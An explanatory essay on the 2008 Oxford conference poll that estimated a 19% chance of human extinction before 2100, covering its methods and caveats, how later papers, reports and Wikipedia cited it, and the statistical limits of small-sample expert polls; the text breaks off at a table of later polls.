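# How informal conference polls become standard estimates of catastrophe risk

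## The 2008 Oxford survey and what its report says

Human extinction has never happened, so researchers can't estimate its probability from past frequency. They rely instead on models, indirect arguments and, very often, opinion. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviewed the sources that put numbers on such risks and found that 45% relied at least in part on subjective judgement, without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument. Some of that opinion comes from straw polls, which quickly survey whoever is present without trying to sample a defined population.

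The figure of 19% for the probability that humanity will die out before 2100 comes from one informal questionnaire, given to participants at a conference in Oxford in July 2008. Sandberg and Bostrom's *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (2008) summarises their answers. It is a five-page technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford University research institute that Nick Bostrom directed and where Anders Sandberg was a research fellow. The 19% has become the survey's headline figure, but the report lists it in the last row of a table, below 24 other figures.

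### The conference

The institute held its conference on global catastrophic risks at the Saïd Business School from 17 to 20 July 2008. It wanted to "advance knowledge and increase academic interest in this neglected area", in the words of its *Global Catastrophic Risks* page, and to let people who study very different dangers discuss the methods they share. The institute used "global catastrophe" to mean serious damage on a world scale. It considered 10,000 deaths too few and 10 million enough, and saw no need yet for an exact threshold between them.

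Bostrom organised the meeting with the astronomer Milan Ćirković. The two had just edited a book, also called *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which the institute launched on the opening evening. Many of the speakers already wrote about catastrophe. Part of the meeting's purpose was to bring together some of the book's authors, according to *Some Pics from the Catastrophic Risk Conference at Oxford* (2008), a post from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, whose director spoke at the meeting.

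The Future of Humanity Institute's provisional programme lists 21 lectures, including three on threats from space, two on nuclear weapons, two on disease and biotechnology, and one each on artificial intelligence, molecular nanotechnology and climate change. Several speakers planned to discuss human judgement. James Hughes said in the *Lecture Abstracts* (2008) that he would describe the over-optimism, over-pessimism and fatalism that affect thinking about the end of the world. Sandberg and two colleagues were due to speak on the difficulty of estimating low-probability, high-stakes risks. The people who filled in the questionnaire were thus attending a meeting where the weakness of such estimates was an announced topic.

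### What the questionnaire asked for

Participants gave their "best guess at the chance" of various disasters before 2100. Researchers call it elicitation when they ask people, usually experts, to state a judgement as a number. Here the number is a subjective probability, a figure from 0% to 100% that measures how strongly someone believes an event will happen. Someone who puts human extinction at 19% is reporting a degree of belief, because they have no record of past cases to consult, as an insurer has for house floods. Bostrom had already used this notion in *Existential Risks* (2002), which defined the probability of a risk as the "best current subjective estimate" of it.

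Subjective probabilities can still be good or bad. The usual test is calibration, which measures how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, a weather forecaster who gives a 20% chance of rain on a hundred days is well calibrated if it rains on about twenty of them. A forecast of extinction has no comparable series of trials, and nobody would be alive to check it if extinction happened.

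Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, class the Oxford survey as simple aggregation, in which someone collects separate opinions and combines them arithmetically. Structured elicitation, a more careful approach, adds a fixed protocol. In the Delphi method, for example, a panel of experts answers a questionnaire, a facilitator returns an anonymous summary of the answers and the reasons behind them, and the experts revise their figures. Other protocols give more weight to experts who do well on test questions with known answers.

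These methods were familiar in Oxford that week. On 21 July, the day after the conference closed, many of its participants joined policymakers for a workshop. The *Record of the Workshop on Policy Foresight and Global Catastrophic Risks* (Tickell et al., 2008) recommends that governments assessing catastrophic risks should use prediction markets, the Delphi method and peer review, and should consider how institutional agendas and cognitive biases might skew the results. The institute published the survey as technical report 2008-1 and the workshop record as 2008-2.

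Sandberg and Bostrom summarized the answers with the median, which is the middle answer when all the answers are sorted by size. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by their number. Suppose five people answer 1%, 2%, 19%, 30% and 60%. The median is 19% and the mean is 22.4%. If the person who answered 60% says 95% instead, the mean rises to 29.4% but the median stays at 19%. This resistance to extreme answers is useful in a small group, but the median does not show how much people disagree. Five people who nearly agree, answering 18%, 18%, 19%, 20% and 20%, also have a median of 19%.

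### The medians

Sandberg and Bostrom list eight causes of disaster at three levels of severity, followed by the overall risk of extinction:

| Cause, before 2100 | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons (number killed) | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI (total killed) | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars (total killed) | 98% | 30% | 4% |
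| Single biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars (total killed) | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Single biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Single biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All acts of nuclear terrorism (total killed) | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Overall risk of extinction | n/a | n/a | 19% |

Molecular nanotechnology here means the hypothetical use of vast numbers of tiny machines to build larger products, including weapons. Superintelligent AI means a machine far more intelligent than humans.

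The median estimates for engineered pandemics were a 30% chance that the deadliest such outbreak before 2100 would kill at least a million people, a 10% chance that it would kill at least a billion, and a 2% chance that it would kill everyone. An event that kills everyone also kills a billion people, so a consistent respondent's estimates can only stay level or fall as the death toll rises. For natural pandemics, the median falls by a factor of 1,200, from 60% for at least a million deaths to 0.05% for extinction. For superintelligent AI, the median is the same for at least a billion deaths as for extinction, which suggests that many respondents thought an AI able to kill a billion people would probably kill everyone.

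Some rows count all deaths from a type of event over the century, while others count only deaths from its single worst instance. The rows also overlap, because every nuclear war is a war, so the extinction column is not a breakdown of the overall 19%. That figure seems to come from a separate question, since it has its own plot of individual answers and its own median in Appendix A, like every other item.

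The list also omits climate change and asteroids, despite the conference lectures on asteroids. Respondents could add risks of their own, and several named climate-induced disasters, ecological or resource crunches, and a totalitarian world government. The table counts only deaths, so it would miss the harm of a permanent world tyranny, which could leave billions alive and still destroy everything humanity could have become. Writers in this field call such an outcome an existential catastrophe, a term that covers human extinction and any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Sandberg and Bostrom's 19% is for extinction alone, so anyone who quotes it as the probability of existential catastrophe is misreporting it.

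Accounts from people who attended help explain the ranking. Ronald Bailey, who covered the conference for the magazine Reason, wrote in *The End of Humanity* (2008) that the speakers on nuclear war and nuclear terrorism acknowledged that neither could wipe out the species. That fits fairly well with the extinction medians of 1% for nuclear war and 0.03% for nuclear terrorism. Michael Brooks, in his New Scientist report *The End of the World Is Not Nigh* (2008), took from the conference the message that "we may never have been safer", at least from the dangers already imagined. He made an exception for nanotechnology and artificial intelligence, which he described as threats that nobody could yet quantify. Nanotechnology weapons and AI have the two highest extinction medians among the eight causes. Respondents gave their largest numbers to the dangers about which the least was known, and such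 numbers are likely to depend heavily on who was guessing.

### The authors' warnings

Directly beneath the table, Sandberg and Bostrom advise readers to take the results "with a grain of salt" and explain why.

Sandberg and Bostrom left blank answers to individual questions (item non-response) out of their calculations, although they note that some respondents may have left a blank to mean zero. Counting those blanks as zero can change the median a lot. Suppose five of nine respondents answer 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 10%, and the other four leave the question blank. The median of the five written answers is 2%, but if all four blanks meant zero, the median of all nine would be 0.5%. The report doesn't give the number of blanks, so readers cannot tell how much this affects the survey's results. Leaving out the blanks also means that different rows may rest on different people's answers.

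The other reasons are psychological. People tend to give an event a higher total probability when someone lists its possible causes. This is the unpacking effect, which the report calls "unpacking bias". A driver may give a low probability that the car will fail tomorrow, then a higher one when reminded of the battery, the starter motor and the fuel pump. People also tend to judge an event more likely when examples come easily to mind, as air crashes do just after one has been in the news. This is the availability heuristic. The report also lists "old-fashioned optimism and pessimism". It does not estimate how far any of these biases moved the answers, or in which direction overall.

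Sandberg was blunter four days after the conference. In *Yaaay! We're doomed!* (2008), a blog post dated 24 July, he wrote that just having people estimate likelihoods is "to invite cognitive biases, politics and mixing up probability with concern". Someone who has spent a career on nuclear disarmament, for example, might give a high number partly to show how much the subject matters. Sandberg also observed that practically every disagreement at the meeting had been about probability of some kind, and that even sensible estimates have a decent chance of being wrong. He was summing up the whole conference and did not mention the survey, so he was not passing judgement on his own questionnaire, although it had asked people for estimates of this kind.

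### What the report leaves out

The report's warnings are candid, but it omits most of the ordinary details of a survey. Sandberg and Bostrom do not state how many people received the questionnaire or how many answered it (a later count of 13 is disputed), so readers cannot calculate a response rate.

The report also does not describe the respondents. Survey researchers normally start from a sampling frame, the list of people they could have asked. The report refers only to "participants", which might cover speakers, institute staff, people who had registered through the conference website, and perhaps reporters. Bailey attended, and disclosed in *Will Humanity Survive the 21st Century?* (2008) that the institute had paid for his travel. The report has no breakdown by field, so nobody can tell whether the 5% for superintelligent AI reflects the views of people who worked on AI or of astronomers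 and virologists. Self-selection could have distorted the results twice, since people chose whether to spend four days on catastrophe and then whether to fill in the form.

The report does not include the questionnaire. It paraphrases the request to participants and reproduces the categories, but omits the full wording, the layout and the order of the items. These details matter because of framing effects, in which wording, response format or order changes people's answers to what is essentially the same question. For example, readers can't tell whether participants estimated the overall risk before or after considering eight specific risks.

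The Future of Humanity Institute's website gives the survey's timing only as "during the conference". The provisional programme listed the lectures on AI and nanotechnology for the final morning, so anyone who handed in the form on Friday or Saturday would not yet have heard them.

In Appendix A, Sandberg and Bostrom plot every answer as a grey dot, shifted slightly so that overlapping dots remain distinguishable, with a bar at the median. Readers can therefore see the spread behind each figure, which many informal polls don't show. However, no table of the underlying values accompanies the plots, and the text does not describe the spread. Someone who copies a median from the table on the first page gets no information about the spread.

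### What a careful reader could conclude in 2008

A reader could conclude that people at this conference considered extinction within the century a serious possibility. Their median estimate was close to one in five, and nothing in the report suggests that they were joking. The ranking of superintelligent AI above natural pandemics is also informative, because its median extinction estimate is a hundred times higher, and a slightly different set of respondents would probably have changed the size of that gap but not its direction. The gap between 5% for AI and 4% for all wars is too small to be informative.

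Nothing in the report justifies attributing the 19% to experts in general or treating it as a measurement of the risk. A fair citation would say roughly that in July 2008 an unstated number of participants at an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks were informally asked for their best guess, and their median estimate of the chance of human extinction before 2100 was 19%.

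## Tracing a quoted probability back to its source

Most people see the 19% figure in a later document that credits the 2008 survey in a sentence or footnote. To judge that citation, they need to know what happened to the figure between the survey and the document they are reading. A figure's citation chain is the sequence of documents through which it passes from its first publication to a later user. In practice the chain branches, because some writers go back to the original and others copy from one another.

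### The procedure

1. Find the earliest document. Follow the references back to the people who collected or calculated the number themselves, and copy out their exact words.
2. List every later document that carries the figure. Search for the original's title and authors, then for the number with a few distinctive words ("19%", "extinction", "2100"), because some writers give a figure without its source.
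3. For each document, record the wording, the caveat, the population named and the use made of the figure. The wording includes the event, the deadline and the type of average.
4. Compare every entry with the earliest document, and not only with the one before it. Several small changes can add up to a large one.
5. Look for mistakes that two documents share.

Shared mistakes are useful for tracing a number because correct copies reveal little about where each writer found it. Two writers who copy a number correctly will agree whether or not either has seen the other's work, but two people working separately are unlikely to make the same odd mistake. Scholars of medieval manuscripts use this reasoning to work out which copy a scribe worked from.

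In the first entry for the 2008 survey, Sandberg and Bostrom report the median from an "informal survey" of "participants", along with their warnings, and do nothing further with it.

The document's status belongs in the record too. The institute published Sandberg and Bostrom's report itself, and the report mentions no reviewers. Oxford University's online archive lists the report's peer review status as "Reviewed (other)", which a hurried reader might take to mean that a journal's referees had checked it.

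### The survey in research papers and reports

Bostrom (2012) put the 19% in a footnote to *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. He described the survey accurately there, calling it an "informal poll", giving the number as a median, and warning that the respondents did not necessarily represent the wider expert community.

In the sentence that carries the footnote, Bostrom goes further, writing that estimates of 10–20% for total existential risk this century are "fairly typical" among people who have examined the issue. He adds that such estimates rely heavily on subjective judgement and that the most reasonable figure might be substantially higher or lower. He supports the range with two figures for extinction alone: the survey's 19% and the 9.5% in the Stern Review, a British government study of the economics of climate change. Someone who puts extinction at 19% must put existential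 catastrophe at 19% or more, so using the survey's figure this way doesn't exaggerate the danger, but the respondents had not answered a question about existential catastrophe. Two figures are also weak evidence that such estimates are "fairly typical", especially since the Stern number was never an estimate, though Bostrom may have had others in mind.

He also described the respondents as "mainly academic experts", a detail missing from the 2008 report. He organised the conference, so he may well have known this. If so, his footnote is also slight evidence about who answered.

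Pamlin and Armstrong (2015) used the survey very differently in *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation*, written for the Global Challenges Foundation, which funds work on worldwide dangers. Their endnotes name the 2008 survey as a source for four of the twelve risks. They tried to give each risk a probability at two levels of harm, mostly for the next 100 years. An "infinite impact" means that all human life ends, or that civilisation collapses into great suffering and never recovers. The lower level, the "infinite threshold", is an event large enough to set off further events that could end that way.

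| Risk in the 2015 report | Infinite threshold | Infinite impact | Nearest 2008 medians (a billion dead; extinction) | Other sources listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic biology | 1% | 0.01% | Engineered pandemic: 10%; 2% | Five |
| Nanotechnology | 0.8% | 0.01% | Weapons: 10%; 5%. Accident: 1%; 0.5% | Four |
| Artificial intelligence | 0–10% | 0–10% | Superintelligent AI: 5%; 5% | One blog post |
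| Unknown consequences | 5% | 0.1% | None | None |

Pamlin and Armstrong present each of these as the "best current estimate", "based on available assessments". Their figure for an infinite impact from synthetic biology is 200 times lower than the survey's median for extinction by an engineered pandemic, and their figure for nanotechnology is 500 times lower than the median for nanotechnology weapons. Yet an infinite impact includes permanent collapse as well as extinction, so it should be more likely than extinction alone. Other sources presumably lowered the figures, but the endnotes don't explain how the sources were combined. The range for AI is centred on the survey's 5%, which may be a coincidence.

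The entry for unknown risks is the strangest, because its only stated source is the survey, and Sandberg and Bostrom's table has no row for them. A reader who follows the reference will not find 5% or 0.1% there. Some respondents did add unknowable threats to the list, and if they also wrote down probabilities, the institute could have held numbers it never published. Armstrong worked there, and he and Pamlin thank Sandberg for his input. A clerical error is just as possible, since their endnote for super-volcanoes introduces a list of sources but contains none.

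Pamlin and Armstrong call their numbers placeholders, describe the AI figures as guesstimates by interested experts, and write that some numbers should be taken "with a large grain of salt". They also tell organisations to begin including the estimates in strategic assessments. Someone who looks up a single risk will find the "best current estimate" on that risk's page, but the strongest warnings are elsewhere.

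Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, stayed much closer to the original. They used two of the survey's medians, 0.05% for extinction by a natural pandemic and 2% for an engineered one, as the first of three models in a cost-effectiveness calculation. They called the survey informal and the estimates "likely highly subjective and unreliable", because the survey did not account for response bias and nobody had calibrated the respondents beforehand, for instance by training them on questions with known answers. Their one error was to write that the survey directly measures the probability of extinction from bioweapons. It recorded opinions, and its question covered all engineered pandemics, including any that start with a laboratory accident.

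In *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse*, the economists Noy and Uher (2022) review solar flares, super-volcanoes, pandemics and AI. In discussing natural pandemics, they accurately describe the survey as an informal survey of participants and report its medians of 5% for a billion deaths and 0.05% for extinction, but leave out its warnings about blanks and biases. On AI, they write that the risk of extinction "may be as high as 5%", and that this was the highest probability in the survey. But the 5% was a median, so at least half of those who answered the question gave 5% or more, and nanotechnology weapons had the same median. Noy and Uher then cite the survey, with two other works, for the view that AI is the most dangerous of their four risks, although the survey's table has no row for solar flares or super-volcanoes.

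### Wikipedia, 80,000 Hours and Vox

Two versions of the Wikipedia article *Global catastrophic risk* show how volunteer editors handled the figure over time. In the earlier one, which dates from after November 2017, they qualified it fully and fairly. They wrote that the survey was informal, that its results should be treated with caution and probably reflected cognitive biases, and that its list of risks omitted some, such as climate change. They also reproduced the extinction column as a table but left out the columns for a million and a billion deaths. Someone had tagged the nuclear war row "citation needed", although the source was given directly below the table.

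The editors described the respondents as experts and didn't mention that the 19% was a median, two changes a reader could easily miss. They also introduced the survey right after a sentence about expert elicitation, so it looks like an example of that method when it was a straw poll.

By October 2021, Wikipedia's *Global catastrophic risk* had cut the caveat to a clause about the survey's limitations and taking its results with a grain of salt. In both versions, the figures appear again further down without any warning. The AI section cites a 2008 survey "by the Future of Humanity Institute" that estimated a 5% probability of extinction by superintelligence, and the biotechnology section presents the 2% figure for engineered pandemics in the same way. Neither section mentions the conference or describes the survey as informal. Someone who reads only the AI section will reasonably assume that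 a research institute ran a proper survey.

The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours also repeated the 19% figure to a wide audience. It described the source as an informal poll at a conference on catastrophic risks and offered the result as an example of what experts believe.

In 2018 an article on the news site Vox gave a range of "5 to 19 percent". The upper end matches the survey's overall median. The lower end may come from the same survey, where 5% is the median estimate for extinction caused by AI and also for extinction caused by nanotechnology weapons. If so, the lower end is the risk from one cause and the upper end is the risk from all causes together, so they are not two estimates of the same thing. But 5% is also the median from a later survey of AI researchers, and it is a round number that many people choose independently, so the figure alone is not enough to identify its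 source.

### Errors that reveal copying

Unusual details in a citation are more useful for tracing a figure than ordinary ones. Pamlin and Armstrong cite the survey in four endnotes, and all four garble the title as "Global catastrophic risks survey civil wars 98.3", once with a colon before "civil". The extra words come from the table on the first page of the 2008 report, where the row for wars reads "Total killed in all wars (including civil wars)", followed by 98%, 30% and 4%.

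Elsewhere in the same endnotes, "Risk Analysis 33.10" means volume 33, issue 10 of that journal. By the same pattern, "civil wars 98.3" would be volume 98, issue 3 of a journal called Civil Wars. That journal exists but is nowhere near its 98th volume. Most likely, a program that builds references automatically mistook the table row for publication details, and the 30 became a 3.

Noy and Uher make the same mistake seven years later, listing the survey as an article in "Civil Wars". They don't cite Pamlin and Armstrong, and they put Sandberg's name first where Pamlin and Armstrong put Bostrom's, so a faulty database record that both pairs used explains the error better than direct copying does. The error shows that neither pair took the reference from the report's title page, where Sandberg and Bostrom had printed the correct form, but it doesn't prove that either pair skipped the report.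 Noy and Uher quote medians for a billion deaths, which they must have got from the full table or from someone who had read it.

Databases contain other errors. One online bibliography lists the abstract of the 2008 survey under a different report, *Global catastrophic risks 2016* (Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2016). The titles are nearly identical, so either a person or a program could have mixed them up. Anyone who relied on the entry would think the 2016 report presented the results of a conference poll.

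Similar wording is weaker evidence of copying than a shared mistake is. Wikipedia's editors wrote "experts on different global catastrophic risks", and Bostrom's footnote has "experts on various global catastrophic risks". The editors used his paper for other parts of the article, so they may have borrowed the phrase, but two people could easily describe such a conference in almost the same words.

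A quoted figure that looks wrong may be correct. A commenter on an internet forum reported that the participants gave humanity a "mean 79%" chance of survival, but the 2008 report's median of 19% for extinction implies a median of 81% for survival. The commenter may have misremembered both the number and the type of average. The figure could also be a correct mean, calculated from the individual answers or by measuring the dots in the appendix, since a few high answers could easily pull the mean for extinction up to 21%, two points above the median. Readers can't tell which explanation is right without the underlying values.

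Careful scholars make mistakes too. Sandberg and Bostrom state the survey's deadline, "before 2100", in their opening sentence, but Beard, Rowe and Fox say in the appendix to their 2020 review of methods that its predictions came with no time frame.

### The record for the 2008 survey

| Document | Wording of the figure | Caveat | Population named | Use | Compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
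| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Median 19%, extinction before 2100 | Grain of salt; blanks; biases | "Participants" | Reporting the results | Starting point |
| Bostrom, 2012 | Median 19%, extinction this century | Informal; not necessarily representative | Mainly academic experts | Support for 10–20% existential risk | Footnote faithful; main text widens the event |
| Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015 | New figures, with the survey listed as a source | General warnings only | Interested experts (for AI) | "Best current estimate" for four risks | Meaning changed |
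| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017 | Medians of 0.05% and 2% for pandemics | Informal; unreliable; response bias; no calibration | Participants; also "experts" | One of three models | Faithful, with one slip |
| Wikipedia, earlier version | 19% by 2100, plus extinction column | Long | Experts | General reference | Main passage faithful; later mentions lose the caveat |
| Wikipedia, October 2021 | 19% by 2100, plus extinction column | Short | Experts | General reference | As above |
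| Noy and Uher, 2022 | Pandemic medians; AI "as high as 5%" | Informal | Participants | Comparing four risks | Pandemics faithful; AI changed |

More of the citations kept the survey's meaning than changed it. In five of the six later entries (two of them versions of one article), the writers first present the survey with its numbers, event and deadline intact, and warn readers at least by calling it "informal". Only Pamlin and Armstrong lost the connection between the survey's answers and the figures credited to it.

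Writers mostly become less accurate about a source when they mention it a second time. Bostrom is less exact in the text than in the footnote below it. Wikipedia's editors gave the caveat once and then reused the numbers without it, and Noy and Uher were accurate about pandemics but not about AI. A reader who checks only a writer's first mention of a source will miss most of these inaccuracies.

Working at the institute that ran the survey made surprisingly little difference to how faithfully people used its results. Armstrong and Snyder-Beattie both worked there, yet of the documents in the table, Armstrong's report uses the survey least faithfully and Snyder-Beattie's paper uses it most carefully.

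The citations that can be found are probably more accurate than the full set. Writers who name the survey are the most likely to describe it properly, and they are also the easiest to find, because a phrase like "experts put the risk at about one in five" leaves almost nothing to search for.

### A figure that no poll produced

The other number in Bostrom's footnote has a worse history. It goes back to the 2006 Stern Review, which compared the cost of cutting emissions now with the damage avoided many decades later. Economists make such comparisons with a discount rate, which gives a benefit less weight for each year it is delayed. One reason to discount is that humanity may go extinct before the benefit arrives, so the review assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction each year.

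To turn that into a figure for a century, start with the chance of surviving one year, which is 0.999. If the risk is the same every year, the chance of surviving a hundred years is 0.999 multiplied by itself a hundred times:

0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905, and 1 − 0.905 = 0.095, or 9.5%.

Multiplying 0.1% by 100 gives 10%, which is slightly too high because humanity can die out only once. In the review, the 0.905 chance of survival meant that a benefit a century away counted for about 90% as much as the same benefit today, before any other adjustment. Nobody had measured the risk of extinction or polled anyone about it.

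Bostrom made clear that the 0.1% was an assumption. He wrote that the review "used" it to calculate a discount rate, and that doing so was equivalent to "assuming" a 9.5% risk. The danger is that later users will overlook this. Rowe and Beard distinguish between probabilities that people use to decide how to spend money on a risk and probabilities that they adopt for other purposes, such as setting a discount rate. They warn that figures of the second kind are "easy to misapply" unless someone first checks that they suit the new use.

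In 2016, the Global Challenges Foundation published its annual report by Cotton-Barratt and colleagues. Wikipedia's editors summarised the report's most quotable claim in the earlier version of their article, writing that an average American is more than five times as likely to die in a human-extinction event as in a car crash. Extinction kills everyone, so each person's yearly chance of dying in it equals the yearly chance that it happens. If that chance is 0.1%, it is more than five times the risk of dying in a car crash wherever crashes kill fewer than one person in 5,000 each year.

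The arithmetic is correct, but the 0.1% is an assumption from the Stern Review. If the Stern Review had assumed 0.01% instead, the ratio would have been ten times smaller and the comparison would have lost its point. That change would have moved the review's discount rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point. In a later clarification, the report described the 0.1% as a modelling assumption, not an estimate of the risk.

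The number stayed in use after the clarification. In October 2021, Wikipedia's editors listed the same 2016 report as estimating an annual probability of extinction of "at least 0.05%", which comes to 4.9% over a century. That is half the Stern figure, and they did not explain the halving. They called it an estimate and, with "at least", presented it as a minimum. They listed it just below the 2008 survey's 19%, as though the two were competing estimates of the same quantity.

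The same list contains a conversion error. The editors gave the philosopher John Leslie's 1996 estimate of a 30% risk over five centuries as "around 9% per century". If the risk is constant, the chance of surviving one century is the fifth root of 0.7, or about 0.931, so the correct figure is 6.9%. Readers can catch such errors by redoing the conversion from one period to another before quoting the result.

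## Checking who answered

A writer can quote a poll word for word and still mislead readers about whose opinions it recorded. "Participants put the risk at 19%" and "experts put the risk at 19%" give the same number, but readers will trust the second more. A writer can decide which wording is fair by asking five questions, which follow the order in which people drop out of a poll.

| Question | Answer for the 2008 survey |
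|---|---|
| Who could have been asked? | Apparently everyone at the conference; no list or total published |
| Who came? | Speakers, institute staff, people who had registered, at least one journalist |
| Who answered? | Reportedly 13 people |
| Who answered this item? | Unknown, because the published medians leave out blanks |
| Whom do people say the result describes? | "Participants" in the original; "experts" or "researchers" later |

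The group shrinks at each of the first four steps, and then the description often makes it sound larger again. Wikipedia's editors called the respondents "experts at a conference". Michael Aird, who collected published estimates of this kind, called them "global catastrophic risk researchers" in *Database of existential risk estimates* (2020). The organisers may have encouraged such descriptions. Before the event, the Future of Humanity Institute announced that it would host "a number of leading experts", but the same page had a registration link for other people.

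### Who goes to a conference on catastrophe

Some attendees had already written chapters on the subject for the organisers' new book. Others chose to spend up to four days on a question that Times Higher Education's *University of Oxford* (2008) gave as "Will the human species survive the 21st century?" People who think the answer is obviously yes, or that nobody can know, have little reason to travel to Oxford to discuss it.

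A made-up example shows how much attendance can skew a poll. Suppose 1,000 scientists work on relevant subjects, and 900 of them put the risk of extinction at 2% while the other 100 put it at 20%. One in five of the more worried scientists attends a conference on extinction, but only one in ninety of the others does. The room then holds 20 worried scientists and 10 others, so its median is 20%, while the median of all 1,000 is 2%. Even if everyone in the room answers, and answers honestly, the poll's median will be ten times the profession's. A conference ten times as large with the same mix of attendees would produce the same error.

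Aird argues that people who estimate existential risks are usually those most concerned about them, and so are arguably selected for "above average pessimism". But people may also become concerned because they have learned more. If so, the scientists who stay away are less informed, and a poll is better without them. Either process could produce the same group of attendees. To tell which one did, a researcher would have to question equally knowledgeable people who stayed away, or find out what the attendees believed before they took up the subject.

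Beard and colleagues describe an unpublished study in which David Manheim questioned specialists outside this circle. He asked experts in infectious disease about a natural disease that kills a billion people. At first they disputed that this could ever happen. Manheim pressed them for a fundamental reason why it was impossible and had them think through what properties such a disease would need. By the end, only one still said it was impossible. In the 2008 survey, the median probability of a natural pandemic on that scale was 5%.

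The disease experts' first answers would have lowered that median, but the experts abandoned them after Manheim argued with them for an hour or however long it took, so those answers were hardly a better guide to the risk. The experts also refused to let Manheim quote them because they thought that even discussing such extreme events could harm their reputations. People with that worry are unlikely to register for a conference on catastrophe risk, however much they know.

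### Expertise in one hazard

Bailey reported in Reason that Bostrom thought the 2008 meeting might be the first to consider the whole range of global catastrophic risks. If Bostrom was right, hardly anyone there could have spent a career studying the overall risk of extinction. The attendees specialized in parts of it or in other subjects.

Judging by lecture titles, only eight of the 24 lecturers in the provisional programme spoke about a cause of disaster in the survey's table. The other 16 included specialists in particle physics, law, insurance, economics and climate. The three who lectured on threats from space had to answer every row as outsiders. A virologist was a specialist on the two pandemic rows and an educated outsider on the other six.

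The mix of respondents affects how to read the 5% for superintelligent AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky was the only lecturer on AI, although others at the meeting, including Bostrom, had written about it. If the respondents resembled the speakers, the 5% mostly reflects the opinion of people who worked on other things. That would make it weaker evidence about AI, but it would also mean that concern in 2008 probably extended beyond people with a professional interest in the subject.

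Outsiders' errors can cancel out under certain conditions, which Rowe and Beard explain using a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet proved in the eighteenth century. Suppose a group votes on whether a statement is true. If each member is slightly more likely to be right than wrong, and they judge independently, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. Each member therefore needs some information that points towards the truth. A virologist has such information about viruses, but may know about nanotechnology weapons only from a chapter or a lecture that everyone else in the room also knows. Averaging thirteen people's impressions of the same lecture summarises the lecture but adds no independent information about the weapons.

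### How many people answered in 2008

The figure of 13 participants comes from a footnote by Aird, not from Sandberg and Bostrom. Aird reports that the published appendix to Beard, Rowe and Fox's 2020 review gives that number.

The count of 13 is uncertain. Rowe and Beard's 2018 working paper, an earlier version of the same review, lists the survey but gives no count. Somebody seems to have added the number between 2018 and 2020, and Aird does not say where it came from. If the reviewers asked Sandberg or Bostrom, as they may have, it is probably right. But the same appendix is wrong about the survey's deadline, as Aird (2020) suspected in the notes to the database. The review's summary also says it covers 13 kinds of hazard, so a mix-up is possible, though there is no evidence of one.

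Readers can check the reported number of respondents by counting the grey dots in each of Sandberg and Bostrom's 25 plots. At least as many people responded as there are dots in the plot with the most. Dots may overlap, which would make a count too low.

The medians give a subtler clue to how many people answered. The median of an odd number of answers is always one of those answers, while the median of an even number is usually the midpoint of the middle two. People tend to guess in round numbers, and 19% is not round. If 13 people answered that question, at least one wrote exactly 19%. If 12 or 14 did, the middle two answers could have been 18% and 20%, or even 8% and 30%, with nobody near 19%. The median of 0.03% for extinction by nuclear terrorism is likewise the midpoint of 0.01% and 0.05%.

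Both figures look slightly more natural with an even number of answers. The count of 13 could still be right, since one person could have left both questions blank. Someone could also have arrived at 19% by adding up their own estimates for the separate causes. Until somebody publishes the underlying answers, writers should say no more than "reportedly 13".

### What thirteen answers can support

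Suppose 13 people did answer the question about overall extinction. The median is the 7th-largest answer. How close would it be to the median of the wider population if the 13 were a random sample?

Each randomly chosen person has a 50% chance of being below the population's median. The 3rd-lowest answer is above that median only if at most two of the 13 people are below it. There is 1 way for nobody to be below it, 13 ways for one person and 78 ways for two, out of 2¹³ = 8,192 equally likely arrangements:

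(1 + 13 + 78) / 8,192 = 92 / 8,192 ≈ 1.1%.

The 11th answer is equally unlikely to be below the population's median, so the range from the 3rd to the 11th answer has about a 98% chance of containing that median.

To see how wide such a range can be, take these invented answers, in percent:

1, 2, 5, 8, 10, 15, **19**, 20, 25, 30, 50, 60, 80

The median is 19%, but the range runs from 5% to 50%, and the typical member of the population might put the risk at either end. Using the narrower range from the 4th to the 10th answer, 8% to 30%, lowers the confidence to about 91%. With 100 answers, the range from the 40th to the 61st, roughly the middle fifth, would contain the population's median with a probability of about 96%.

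This calculation accounts only for random sampling error. The 2008 respondents were not drawn at random from any population, so "98% confidence" does not apply to them. They also may not have answered independently, a problem that Rowe and Beard raise about conference surveys in general. If two colleagues agreed on a figure beforehand, their two answers provide little more information than one.

Blanks that meant zero could matter just as much. Counting four blanks as zeros would bring the total to 17 answers, and the median would be the 5th lowest of the original 13 instead of the 7th. In the invented example, it would fall from 19% to 10%.

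A blank is more likely to have meant zero in some rows than in others. Few people at this conference can have thought extinction was impossible, so a blank for the overall risk probably meant "I don't know". A blank for extinction by nuclear terrorism could easily have meant zero. Leaving out blanks that meant zero is therefore most likely to have inflated the smallest medians in the table. Leaving out people who thought the number unknowable creates a different problem, because the result then describes only those who were willing to guess.

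### Other polls of small groups

Organisers and researchers ran several similar polls over the next 13 years. Two took place at conferences. One was at AGI-09, a 2009 meeting on artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human abilities), and the other was at the Winter Intelligence conference, which the Future of Humanity Institute held in Oxford in 2011. The philosopher Vincent Müller and Bostrom then polled four groups with different connections to AI and published the results in 2014. David Denkenberger, who studies how to feed people after a global disaster, sent catastrophic risk researchers a short survey, and Aird recorded it in the database. In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), polled people working on long-term risks from AI and published the answers in *Existential risk from AI survey results* (2021).

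All of these polls predate today's AI systems. They are useful now as a record of what some people once thought, and as examples of who answers such polls.

| Poll | Invited | Answered | Question | Result |
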